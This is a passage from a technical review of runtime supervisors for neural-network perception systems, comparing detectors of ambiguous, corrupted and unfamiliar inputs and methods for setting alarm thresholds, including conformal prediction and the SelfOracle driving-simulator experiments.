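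| Harmless steering error | Not applicable | Depends on how unusual the image or its activations are | Should raise an alarm if the predictions vary |

Failures of the whole system are hard to turn into a test that software can run, even though they seem the natural target for a supervisor. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that must not collide with a person. Its monitor can compare the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. A car's emergency brake also has to distinguish pedestrians from other vehicles, which it can't do from the laser signal alone, and stopping for every object would make the car close to useless. The car therefore needs a neural network to interpret its camera images, and the supervisor has to assess that network.

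### Ambiguous inputs

Ordinary test sets contain too few ambiguous inputs to show whether a supervisor detects them. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 images with the highest softmax entropy among the 10,000 in the MNIST test set, and judged only 18 possibly ambiguous. The rest included invalid images and clear digits for which the network's prediction was uncertain. An input near a network's decision boundary need not be ambiguous, because poor training can put the boundary in the wrong place.

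They therefore generated ambiguous images with their own tool, AmbiGuess. For each pair of classes, it trains autoencoders on only those two classes, so that the images' short codes form two clusters with a gap between them. Decoding a point from the gap gives an image with features of both classes, such as a figure that is part 0 and part 7. Another component estimates the probability of each class, and the test set includes only images whose two probabilities differ by at most 0.25.

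Weiss and colleagues made 20,000 training images and 10,000 test images this way for MNIST, and the same numbers for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes. They added the ambiguous training images to the networks' ordinary training data so that the ambiguous test images would not also be unfamiliar. The resulting networks classified 53% of the ambiguous digits correctly. The correct label was among the two most probable classes for 98% of them, as one would expect of images with two plausible readings.

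They then tested 16 supervisors on four kinds of difficult input: ambiguous images, adversarial images, corrupted images, and invalid images, meaning clothing shown to a digit classifier or digits shown to a clothing classifier. They used four network designs and trained each five times. These are some of the AUROC values for separating each kind from ordinary test images, with MNIST first and Fashion-MNIST second:

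| Supervisor | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus maximum | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.73 |
| Ensemble, average softmax | 0.97 / 0.90 | not tested | 0.84 / 0.75 | 0.85 / 0.64 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.84 / 0.57 | not tested | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.88 / 0.70 |
| Distance surprise | 0.48 / 0.31 | 0.93 / 0.85 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.90 |
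| Mahalanobis surprise | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| Autoencoder error | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.49 |

The softmax scores detected ambiguity very well, and the surprise scores did not detect it at all. On adversarial, corrupted and invalid images, the surprise scores mostly did better than the softmax scores. The two ensemble rows differ because mutual information measures only how far the networks disagree. If every network outputs (0.5, 0.5), they are all uncertain but agree, so the mutual information is zero. The autoencoder failed on digits shown to a clothing classifier because an autoencoder that can rebuild detailed pictures of clothes can also rebuild a plain digit.

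Mahalanobis surprise scored about 0.3, worse than guessing, so it usually rated ambiguous images as more familiar than real ones. The design may explain this, since the training data contained 20,000 images from the same generator and generated images probably vary less than real handwriting. The mixed training also helped the softmax scores. The average entropy for ambiguous digits was 1.22 after mixed training, compared with 0.73 after training only on ordinary digits. The contrast between the two kinds of score is probably real, but it may be smaller for a network trained on few ambiguous inputs.

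As in the earlier tests of surprise adequacy, a supervisor gets credit for flagging a corrupted image even if the network classified it correctly.

Weiss and colleagues use the example of a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images to explain why the cause of an alarm matters. If the patient has an implant of a kind missing from the training data, a human expert can label the image and developers can retrain the system on it. If the image doesn't contain enough information, the useful output is a probability that helps the patient decide whether to have further tests. If someone has uploaded a picture that isn't an ultrasound image, the system should refuse to answer. Weiss and colleagues conclude that developers who want to catch every kind of difficult input need several different supervisors.

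### Is unfamiliarity the wrong target?

Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge supervisors by the wrong outputs they catch, and that detecting unfamiliar inputs is only a stand-in for this. One of their objections is that nobody can say exactly where unfamiliarity begins. The network that got 80% of moderately brightened photographs right got 55% right at the next level of brightening and 38% at the one after, so any line between familiar and unfamiliar would be arbitrary. But it is easy to check whether an output is wrong on labelled data.

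The experimenters also tested how much a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would help. They paired each of three familiar image datasets with nine unfamiliar ones: three with new classes, three with corruptions and three with adversarial attacks. With two network designs, this gave 54 scenarios. Because they knew which set each image came from, they could simulate the detector by rejecting every unfamiliar image and accepting every familiar one.

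Even in the scenarios with new classes, where the network is always wrong about unfamiliar images, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them on familiar images. It missed more under corruptions and attacks, where it also rejected many correct outputs.

The share of missed errors would be much larger where new objects are rare. If 1 in 100 live inputs showed an object of an unknown class, the network that gets 6.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs wrong would make 100 errors on unknown objects and about 624 on familiar ones in every 10,000 inputs. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch 100 of these 724 errors, or 14%, and miss the rest.

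The choice of target can also change which supervisor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six supervisors, including Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the activations of the training images and rejects any input that falls outside them. It caught the largest share of wrong outputs but did not stand out in the same way when the task was to catch unfamiliar inputs. They raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77% on average, with almost no loss of precision, by leaving out the training images that the network misclassifies, because these make the boxes too large.

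Their argument about evaluation is convincing, but it doesn't give developers a reason to stop looking for unfamiliar inputs. An object of an unknown class always produces a wrong output, so rejecting it is never a mistake. Guérin and colleagues themselves recommend including unfamiliar images in tests of error detection, which papers on the subject rarely do. Ferreira and colleagues add that a supervisor may catch errors well under one threat and badly under another, so developers need to know which threats are likely and test the supervisor against each. The type of threat also limits which fallbacks are useful. For example, when an object belongs to an unknown class, a fallback that chooses from the same list of classes can't be relied on for a better answer.

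Another reason to flag unfamiliar inputs, even those the network gets right, is that a supervisor's measured rates may not hold in new conditions, as happened with the corrupted digits.

### Operating domain, distribution and model scope

Dario and colleagues, some of whom also made the argument against out-of-distribution detection, keep three of the targets and give each its own monitor. An operating-domain monitor checks the designers' rules, often with data from other sensors. A distribution monitor compares the input with the training data. A model-scope monitor checks the network's activations or outputs for signs of error. They class surprise scores, which many papers call out-of-distribution detectors, as model-scope monitors because unusual activations can come from an unusual input or from an error in processing an ordinary one, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

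Their runway experiment used one monitor of each type. The operating-domain monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude fit a normal approach, for example whether it is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway. The distribution monitor computes four properties of the image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejects the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images. The model-scope monitor is a version of Outside-the-Box. On the ordinary test images, the results work out as follows:

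| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Share of correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 23% | 20% |
| Distribution | 20% | 19% |
| Model scope | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

A supervisor that rejected a fifth of the images at random would catch about 20% of the errors and reject about 20% of the correct outputs. The operating-domain and distribution monitors did hardly any better, because on these images, breaking a rule or looking unusual had almost no relation to whether the network was wrong. The monitors may still have worked as intended, since the rules forbid an approach from the wrong angle whether or not the network finds the runway.

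Dario and colleagues describe the three monitors as complementary. Together they caught 48% of the errors, close to the 51% or so expected if each monitor caught errors independently of the others.

A second experiment added five kinds of corruption at three levels of severity, and here the distribution monitor made more of a difference. Three of the fifteen results, again converted into shares, show how much depended on the corruption:

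| Corruption | Images the network got wrong | Distribution monitor: errors caught | Distribution monitor: correct outputs rejected | Model-scope monitor: errors caught | Model-scope monitor: correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Severe noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |

In severe fog and noise, the distribution monitor rejected nearly everything. This was clearly right for noise, where most outputs were wrong. In fog, the network handled 71% of the images correctly, so most of the alarms were false. Dario and colleagues accept these false alarms because they expect such corruptions to be rare. Their written operating domain excludes fog, but the operating-domain monitor could not enforce this because it checks only position and attitude.

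The model-scope monitor did worst when the network did. Under severe noise, it rejected a larger share of the correct outputs than of the wrong ones. Dario and colleagues point out that whatever disturbs the network also disturbs a monitor that relies on its internal values. A simpler cause may also be that the monitor learns from the activations of detected runways, so it may have nothing to check when the network misses a runway entirely. The result is a good reason to keep a distribution monitor that doesn't depend on the network.

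### Confident errors

Some errors cannot be detected by any score that uses only the network's last hidden layer. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on images of dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, so the two produced almost the same activations. Mahalanobis surprise separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, little better than guessing.

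A classifier computes its softmax output from e(x), the activations of its last hidden layer. If an image x₁ of a dog and an image x₂ of a cat have e(x₁) = e(x₂), they get the same softmax output and the same value for every score calculated from e(x). No threshold on such a score can then reject the dog and accept the cat. A score that uses the image itself, an earlier layer or a different network might still separate them.

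The problem also occurs in larger networks. Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, with thresholds set to accept 95% of the familiar images. On average, softmax scores and closely related scores then accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar images. In a test with text, the scores accepted more than 95% of the sentence pairs from SNLI, an unfamiliar collection. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the network may well have classified many of those pairs correctly, and a supervisor aimed at wrong outputs should accept those.

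Several obvious remedies did not solve the problem. Li, Lu and colleagues tried adding an "anything else" class, training a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network then put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The problem shrank only slowly as networks got larger.

They also argue that ensembles and similar methods measure the wrong thing, because unlimited familiar data would eliminate uncertainty about the network's parameters, yet unfamiliar inputs would still exist. But that uncertainty would vanish only if familiar data could determine all the parameters. In Young's example with the hidden coin flip, no amount of familiar data removes the uncertainty about the other type of input. Whether the members of a real ensemble still disagree about unfamiliar inputs after training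 on a lot of data therefore has to be tested case by case.

*Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019), an early attempt to compare supervisors on equal terms, had already reported confident errors. Until then, researchers had mostly tested each supervisor on a scenario and metric of their own choosing. The paper's framework sets six test cases that pair familiar images with unfamiliar ones, such as sunny motorways with foggy ones, and requires all supervisors in a comparison to monitor the same network. Four plots and seven metrics describe each result, including AUROC and the share of unfamiliar inputs the supervisor accepts when it rejects 95% of the familiar ones.

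One of the plots shows how the error rate among accepted inputs changes as the supervisor accepts fewer. With a good score, the error rate should fall to zero. Henriksson and colleagues tested one minus the maximum on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 91.9% accuracy, using equal numbers of CIFAR-10 images and images from another collection. The AUROC was 0.857, but the error rate never reached zero because some of the inputs with the lowest scores were errors. To restore the original accuracy, the supervisor could accept only 23% of all inputs, although half were CIFAR-10 images.

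An autoencoder detected both fog and city streets perfectly in the simulated motorway test, with an AUROC of 1. The test included no driving network, so it doesn't show that the autoencoder can predict errors. The framework also counts every unfamiliar image as an error by definition. But the second image collection in the CIFAR-10 test included animals and vehicles, some from CIFAR-10's own classes, and the classifier may have labelled some of those correctly.

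## Setting the threshold

Developers have to choose a supervisor's threshold before they know which failures will occur. Weiss and Tonella argue that this rules out the usual way of tuning a classifier, by trying many thresholds and keeping the one with the best balance of misses and false alarms. Developers can only measure that balance on failures they have already collected, which may be nothing like those that occur in use. Suppose a team's recorded failures all come from heavy rain and score around 0.8. A threshold of 0.6 would look excellent, but it would miss every failure if low sun later caused failures that scored 0.4.

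False alarms under nominal conditions are much easier to measure than misses, because nominal data are plentiful. Developers therefore usually choose an acceptable false alarm rate ε and set the threshold t to keep the supervisor near that rate on nominal data. This puts no limit on misses. A supervisor that scored inputs at random could meet a 5% target, but it would catch only about 5% of the errors.

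Occasionally the task supplies a threshold. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) presents a score intended as a lower bound on the size of the prediction error. A factory that cannot tolerate errors above some size can use that size as the threshold. Most scores have no such link to the error, so their thresholds have to come from data.

### Quantiles of validation scores

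The simplest method is to compute the score for every input in a validation set and put the threshold at a high quantile of those scores. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* suggests the 95% or 99% quantile. With 10,000 validation images, a threshold at the 95% quantile rejects the 500 images with the highest scores.

The threshold depends on which inputs' scores are used to set it. Weiss and Tonella control the false positive rate, so they need the scores of inputs that the network classifies correctly. If a traffic-sign classifier gets 8,100 of 10,000 images right, a 10% target allows the supervisor to reject 810 of those, plus all the misclassified images that score above the threshold. A threshold that rejects 10% of all images rejects only 1,000 in total, and many of those will be errors. Setting the threshold this way requires no labels, but it leaves the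 false positive rate uncontrolled.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) also requires that the validation data come from the same distribution as the live data, and that developers have not used them to choose between networks or decide when to stop training. A network chosen because it did well on certain images will probably score higher on those images than on new ones.

A small validation set also makes the false positive rate harder to control. With 1,000 correctly classified inputs and a 5% target, the true rate will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of the target. With 100 inputs, the margin is about 4 points, so a supervisor meant to reject 5% of correct outputs could easily reject 8%.

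### A fitted Gamma distribution

Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, fit a curve to the nominal scores and read the threshold off the curve. Their supervisor, SelfOracle, monitors steering networks in a driving simulator, and its score is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder. If the error of each pixel roughly follows a bell curve, the average of the squared errors should roughly follow a Gamma distribution, which covers only positive numbers and has a long right tail. Its density at a score s is

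f(s) = bᵃ · sᵃ⁻¹ · exp(−b·s) / Γ(a)

where a is the shape, b is the rate, and Γ(a) is a constant that makes the total area 1. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the autoencoder on images of nominal driving and record the errors.
2. Find the a and b under which the recorded errors are most likely. For any given a, the best b is a divided by the mean error. No formula gives a itself, so the software finds it by repeated approximation.
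3. Choose t so that the area under the curve to its right is ε. If F(s) is the area to the left of s, then t = F⁻¹(1 − ε).

On one driving dataset, Stocco and colleagues get a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the mean error is 15/392, or 0.038. The threshold is then about 0.056 for an accepted false-alarm rate of 5%, about 0.065 for 1%, and about 0.076 for 0.1%.

These thresholds lie close together, so a small change in the scores has a large effect on the false alarm rate. If slightly dimmer light raised every reconstruction error by 10%, the threshold set to reject 1% of nominal frames would reject about 3%.

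A fitted curve gives a threshold even when ε is so small that hardly any recorded errors lie beyond the threshold. But developers can only check the fit where they have plenty of data, and for a small ε the threshold lies in the tail, where they have little. The likelihood calculation also treats the frames as independent. Stocco and colleagues recorded 124,638 training images at 10 to 13 frames per second, over a few dozen laps of three tracks, so neighbouring images are nearly identical and the data contain much less information than the same number of independent images would. The errors also come from images that the autoencoder was trained on, which it probably reconstructs slightly better than new ones. This would make the threshold a little too low.

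### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction gives an exact bound on false alarms for any score, without assuming a curve. It requires n nominal inputs that played no part in training, called the calibration set. To bound false positives, the developers use only inputs that the network gets right. They sort the n scores from lowest to highest and compute

k = ⌈(1 − ε)(n + 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The threshold goes just above the k-th lowest score. With 99 calibration inputs and ε = 5%, k is 95, so the supervisor rejects anything that scores higher than the 95th.

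To prove this, we add the score of a new nominal input to the list, which then has n + 1 scores. If the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new score has the same chance of landing in each of the n + 1 places. The chance that it lands in the first k places is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − ε, so the chance of a false alarm is at most ε. If no two scores are equal, the chance of a false alarm is also more than ε − 1/(n + 1), so the threshold is not much higher than it needs to be.

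Independent draws from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable, but consecutive video frames are not because each resembles the one before. Calibration data from summer are also not exchangeable with live data from winter.

A stricter target requires more calibration data. If the formula gives a k larger than n, no calibration score can serve as the threshold, and the only safe choice is never to raise an alarm. Avoiding this requires at least 19 calibration inputs for a 5% target, 99 for a 1% target, and 999 for a 0.1% target.

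The bound holds only on average, both over operating conditions and over the calibration sets that the developers might have drawn. If a fifth of its inputs come at night, a supervisor could reject 1% of correct outputs by day and 21% at night and still meet a 5% target. With 99 calibration inputs and the same target, about one calibration set in six gives a true false-alarm rate above 7%.

Conformal prediction can limit misses instead, if developers have labelled examples of what the monitor should detect. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) build monitors that check whether a camera image resembles a reference image, such as a picture of a robot holding an object, in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*. An image counts as a match if its distance from the reference is below a threshold. To set the threshold, they record the largest distance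 among the truly matching frames in each calibration run and apply the conformal rule to these distances. With probability at least 1 − ε, the monitor then recognizes every matching frame in a new run. In a simulated navigation task with ε = 10%, replacing a threshold chosen for the best balance with the conformal one raised the share of matching frames found for one goal from 83% to 93% and lowered precision from 87% to 79%.

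A supervisor's developers could do the same with recorded failures. The bound would then cover only failures exchangeable with the recorded ones, so the problem of the rain and the low sun would arise again.

### Frames, windows and trips

A false-alarm rate of 1% can refer to a single frame, a window of a few seconds or a whole trip, and false alarms are far more frequent if it refers to frames than if it refers to trips. Consider a camera that records 10 frames per second and a supervisor that wrongly rejects 1% of nominal frames. If the errors were independent across frames, a 30-frame window would have a 26% chance of containing at least one false alarm, and a ten-minute trip would almost certainly contain one. If the supervisor always accepted or rejected all the frames in a window together, the window's rate would stay at 1%. Errors in real video are partly correlated, so the window's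 rate falls between 1% and 26%.

Bounding the false-alarm rate per window has the same problem over a longer period. A ten-minute trip has 200 three-second windows. If each window has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the windows are independent, 87% of trips would include at least one. To keep that share at 5%, the rate per window would have to be about 0.026%, or one in 3,900.

SelfOracle averages the errors of the last few frames and compares the average with the threshold, to avoid alarms caused by one odd frame. Averaging delays the alarm. With a ten-frame average, if the error jumps from 0.038 to 0.080, the average takes five frames, or about half a second, to pass the threshold of 0.056.

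Smoothing also means that the threshold no longer gives the false-alarm rate it was set for, because Stocco and colleagues fit the Gamma curve to the errors of single frames, and averages vary less than single values. If frames were independent, the average of ten nominal errors would almost never reach 0.056.

Stocco and colleagues then count false alarms in windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds, leaving out any that directly follow another false alarm. On nominal drives with NVIDIA's steering network DAVE-2, the 5% target led to false alarms in 2.4% to 5.0% of windows, depending on which of four autoencoders they used. The 1% target led to rates between zero and 1.0%. These rates only weakly support the fit, because the targets apply to single frames and the results to windows of smoothed scores. The agreement is probably partly luck. They also mention 0.1% and 0.01% as possible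 targets, but in their experiments the supervisor raised almost no alarms, true or false, with targets below 1%.

Setting the threshold on the same unit as the target is safer. For a bound per window, developers take the highest smoothed score in each nominal window and calibrate on those maxima. For a bound per trip, they use the highest score in each trip. Each trip then counts as one data point, so a 5% bound needs at least 19 trips, however many frames they contain. The trips must also be exchangeable with each other, which is more plausible than assuming that frames are.

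Recent monitors for robot arms use a refined version called functional conformal prediction, in which the threshold changes during a run. Scores may be higher while a robot grasps an object than while it moves through empty space, even when everything goes well. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, set the threshold as follows:

1. Split the successful calibration runs into two groups.
2. From the first group, compute the mean score μⱼ at each moment j and a scale mⱼ for how far successful runs stray from it.
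3. For each run in the second group, find the largest value of (sⱼ − μⱼ)/mⱼ over the whole run, where sⱼ is the score at moment j.
4. Take the 1 − ε quantile of these maxima, called q, and set the threshold at moment j to μⱼ + q·mⱼ.

Each run contributes one maximum, so the target applies to the whole run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses the same kind of threshold and guarantees that the share of new successful runs with any false alarm is at most ε, provided those runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs.

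Liu and colleagues also tried a separate quantile for each moment, which limits false alarms at that moment but not over the whole run. They tested both methods on a robot arm controlled by OpenVLA, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. With separate quantiles, the first alarm in a failed run came on average 15% of the way through, against 45% with the whole-run method. But many of the early alarms must have been false, because the average of the accuracies on failed and successful runs was only 62%, against 74% with the whole-run method.

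They point out that their own thresholds don't carry the exact guarantee, because step 4 uses ordinary quantiles. The difference matters when there are few runs. With about 35 runs for that step and a 5% target, the conformal rule would pick the largest of the 35 maxima. The ordinary quantile falls between the 33rd and 34th, and a new successful run would exceed it 6% to 8% of the time.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance of any false alarm during a run and needs no calibration set. Its monitor checks a barrier certificate, a function of the system's state whose value should not rise on average from one step to the next. If that condition holds, the function's starting value limits the chance that the system ever becomes unsafe. The monitor keeps a running measure of evidence, M, which starts at 1. At each step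 it multiplies M by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in the function's value and λ is a sensitivity chosen before the step. It raises an alarm when M reaches 1/ε, where ε is the target false-alarm probability, so a 5% target gives a threshold of 20. With λ = 1, a rise of 0.1 at every step would trigger the alarm after 32 steps.

While the condition holds, M does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/ε is at most ε, however long the run lasts. But the method needs a quantity whose average must not rise. Nothing requires this of an uncertainty score, so a similar test would first need nominal data to establish what average to expect. An alarm is evidence that the certificate has stopped holding, not a prediction that the system is about to fail.

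### Joining two monitors

A system with two monitors often raises an alarm when either one does, so its false-alarm rate can exceed the bound on each monitor. If each monitor raises a false alarm on at most a fraction ε of successful runs, the combined rate can reach 2ε if their false alarms never coincide.

Liu and colleagues' robot monitor, ReAP, has two such parts. A detector evaluates the current camera image, and a predictor estimates the risk of the robot's next movement. In one test with OpenVLA and ε = 15%, the robot completed 75 of 150 runs. The detector raised false alarms on 14 of the successful runs and the predictor on 13. Combined with OR, they raised false alarms on 21, or 28%, just under the 30% limit. The combination caught 62 of the 75 failures, compared with 45 for the detector alone and 58 for the predictor alone.

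Requiring both monitors to raise an alarm keeps the bound at ε, since the combination can't raise more false alarms than either monitor alone. In the same test, this rule produced only 6 false alarms but caught only 41 failures. Developers who want the OR rule and a total of ε can set each monitor to ε/2. They can also put both scores on a common scale, take the larger one each time and calibrate that as a single score, which uses more of the allowed false-alarm rate when the monitors' false alarms overlap. With three monitors each set to ε, the OR rule's limit is 3ε. The three runway monitors described earlier together rejected 39% of correct outputs, not far below the 47% sum of their separate rates.

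### Accuracy and acceptance at a fixed target

Weiss and Tonella's 2021 study, the source of the earlier results on traffic signs and corrupted images, tested how nominal false-alarm targets perform on four image tasks. They combined three kinds of model (a single network, Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble) with several scores to make 11 supervisors, except on ImageNet, where they used ready-made networks and had no ensembles. They set thresholds for targets of 1%, 5% and 10%.

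Their S-score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the supervised accuracy, meaning the accuracy on accepted inputs:

S = 2 · (supervised accuracy) · (acceptance rate) / (supervised accuracy + acceptance rate)

The table below shows the results for one minus the maximum softmax value at the 10% target. The last column applies the same formula to a network with no supervisor, which accepts everything. That column is not from the study.

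| Images | Accuracy without supervisor | Supervised accuracy | Acceptance rate | S-score | S-score if everything is accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 82% | 90% | 80% | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 82% | 89% | 81% | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| MNIST, ordinary | 96% | 99% | 88% | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| MNIST, corrupted | 74% | 96% | 48% | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 81% | 97% | 75% | 0.85 | 0.90 |
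| Traffic signs, corrupted | 79% | 97% | 70% | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 74% | 84% | 79% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 50% | 75% | 54% | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Supervised accuracy is higher than unsupervised accuracy in every row, and Weiss and Tonella conclude that any of their supervisors is better than none. However, the S-score is highest without a supervisor in every row. The score is a harmonic mean that gives equal weight to accuracy and the share of inputs accepted, and a supervisor rejects many inputs to remove each error. Weiss and Tonella note that developers can weight the two parts differently. For safety-critical uses they would have to, because equal weighting favors running without a supervisor.

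The choice of target made a large difference on the corrupted digits. With the 1% target, the supervisor accepted 82% of them instead of 48%, but accuracy on the accepted digits was only 84% instead of 96%. The S-score is higher with the 1% target, at 0.83 against 0.64, despite the lower accuracy. Which setting is better depends on how harmful an error is compared with a rejection.

No score ranked best on every task. The entropy of an ensemble's averaged output had an average rank of 1.3 on CIFAR-10 but 10.25 out of 11 on traffic signs. One minus the maximum averaged 9.7 on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 on traffic signs. The share of an ensemble's networks that disagree with the chosen class had the best average rank, 3.9, over the three tasks with all 11 supervisors.

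That first place may be partly due to how the threshold works. With 20 networks, the share can only be 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on, so developers often can't hit the target exactly. On ordinary digits at the 10% target, this supervisor accepted 95% of the images, while nearly all the others accepted 87% or 88%. In effect, it had a looser target, which helps its S-score. Weiss and Tonella found that 20 networks or dropout runs were enough for the other scores, but that this one may need substantially more for a precise threshold. No supervisor was best throughout, so they advise developers to compare several on the system they will supervise.

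### New conditions and retrained networks

A fixed threshold no longer bounds the false positive rate when the scores of correctly handled inputs change, whether it was set with a quantile, a Gamma curve or the conformal rule. On the corrupted digits, the false positive rate was about 7% even with a 1% target, judging from the rounded figures. Conformal prediction is no more robust here than a plain quantile, because its proof requires exchangeable scores and corrupted images are not exchangeable with clean ones.

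A smaller change, such as a switch to new tasks, can also push the false-alarm rate well above its target. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds for several robot monitors so that 5% of successful validation runs would raise a false alarm. One monitor counts how long the arm has gone without moving noticeably. On new runs of familiar tasks, it raised false alarms in about 7% of successes, and the excess over 5% could be partly chance. Another monitor reads the controlling network's internal values. On tasks missing from its validation data, its false-alarm rate averaged 26.5%, over five times the target, although its scores still ranked failures above successes well.

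Developers can restore the bound by recalibrating on successful runs from the new conditions, but this doesn't make the score any better at detecting failures. When Liu and colleagues trained ReAP on some tasks and recalibrated it on others, its average accuracy over failed and successful runs was 68%, compared with 77% when they trained it on all the tasks.

Some monitors recalibrate themselves continuously. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a common rule, which changes the threshold after every input:

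new t = t + η(e − ε)

Here e is 1 if the input raised an alarm and 0 if it did not, and η is the size of the adjustment. Each alarm raises the threshold, and each step without an alarm lowers it slightly. As long as the threshold stays within a limited range, the long-run share of alarms settles at ε whatever the inputs look like.

The drawback is that the threshold also adapts to faults. Suppose fog suddenly adds 0.2 to every score and η is 0.01. Atarmla proves that the fog causes about 0.2/0.01 = 20 extra alarms, however long it lasts. After that the threshold is 0.2 higher, and the alarm rate is back on target even if the network is now wrong half the time. If the fog thickens slowly and adds 0.0001 per frame, a 5% alarm rate rises only to 6% and stays there until the scores stop climbing. An engineer watching the alarm rate might not notice. A larger η ends the extra alarms sooner, while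 a smaller one makes the threshold adjust too slowly to harmless changes.

A better decision rule can't remove the problem entirely. Suppose a monitor must tolerate harmless drifts in the score of up to v per step in either direction. If a fault raises the score by 2v per step while a harmless drift lowers it by v, the result looks exactly like a harmless upward drift. Atarmla shows that no decision rule, including sequential tests of the kind Cao and colleagues use, can raise alarms on the fault without also raising them on a harmless upward drift. Their own test does not require the monitor to tolerate drift. Its false-alarm bound holds under new conditions as long as the certificate's condition holds, and once that condition fails, an alarm is correct by definition.

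Retraining the network changes its softmax scores, its activations and which inputs it gets wrong, even if operating conditions stay the same. Calibration scores from the old network are not exchangeable with live scores from the new one, so developers have to recompute them on data that the new network has not trained on. A team may want to add old validation images that raised alarms to the training set, but it then can't use those images to set the new threshold.

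Retraining the main network has less effect on the threshold for a score that doesn't use that network. An autoencoder gives the same reconstruction error for the same image before and after the steering network is retrained, so its share of alarms on a fixed set of nominal images stays the same. But the new network may steer the car along a different line, which changes the images the autoencoder receives. It may also correctly handle some rejected images that the old network got wrong, so alarms that were correct become false even though the scores haven't changed.

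## Predicting failures of self-driving cars in simulation

Most experiments with driving supervisors use lane-keeping networks trained on recordings of a person driving. Researchers score the supervisor on whether it raises an alarm in the last few seconds before the car leaves the road or hits something.

### Misbehaviour of the whole car

Stocco and Calzana, who developed the SelfOracle supervisor, give two reasons for not labelling a single steering angle as wrong. Nobody knows the best angle on a new stretch of road, and even if they did, it would be hard to say in advance how many degrees off counts as an error. In their example, a network approaching a right-angle bend might choose one angle at 60 mph and half that angle at 30 mph.

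They therefore define a network as misbehaving in a test if its outputs cause the system that contains it to break one of the system's requirements. A burst tyre that sends the car into a ditch would not count. Jerky steering could count if the requirements include comfort, but the experiments cover only collisions and leaving the road. Both are easy to detect in a simulator, which can report whenever the car touches anything other than the road. The simulator then puts the car back on the track, so one drive can produce many failures.

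### Labelling the seconds before a crash

The definition settles what counts as a failure, but not when the alarm should come. Stocco and Calzana cut each recorded drive into windows and label them by working backwards from each failure. Suppose the car leaves the road at frame 1,000, with the camera recording 10 to 12 frames per second:

1. Frames 950 to 999 are the reaction period, which lasts 4 to 5 seconds. The fallback would need this time, so an alarm that starts here is too late to count.
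2. Frames 920 to 949 are the anomalous window. An alarm here is correct, and silence is a miss.
3. Earlier frames form normal windows of 30 frames each, where any alarm is false.
4. Frames 1,001 to 1,060 are the healing period, when the car is getting back on course. Nothing in it counts.

These rules are strict about both early and late alarms. An alarm at frame 900 counts as false even if the fog that triggered it sends the car off the road eight or more seconds later. If the alarm comes at frame 955, the failure counts as missed, although braking at that point might have prevented it. A second failure gets its own anomalous window only if it comes at least 141 frames (about 12 to 14 seconds) after the first. This is probably why the main results cover only 526 of the dataset's 765 recorded failures.

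### SelfOracle's results

The SelfOracle experiment used three driving networks: NVIDIA's DAVE-2, Epoch, and Chauffeur. Each drove on three tracks in Udacity's simulator under eight conditions: the sunshine of the training data, a day-and-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the cycle combined with each kind of weather. This gave 72 simulations of two laps each, at up to 30 mph. The light and weather effects grew stronger and weaker over 60 seconds, so the cars met mild and severe versions along the track. In sunshine, all three networks could drive several laps without a failure.

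Stocco and Calzana computed SelfOracle's reconstruction error with four autoencoders and with a recurrent network, which predicts the current image from the ones before it. For comparison, they rebuilt the input check from DeepRoad, an earlier system whose code was not available. This check uses an image classifier to extract features from each image, reduces them to three numbers, and measures how far these numbers are from those of 3,000 training images.

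The table gives totals for all three driving networks, at thresholds set for false-alarm rates of 5% and 1%. Precision is calculated from the drives with altered light or weather, and the nominal false-alarm rate from the sunny drives.

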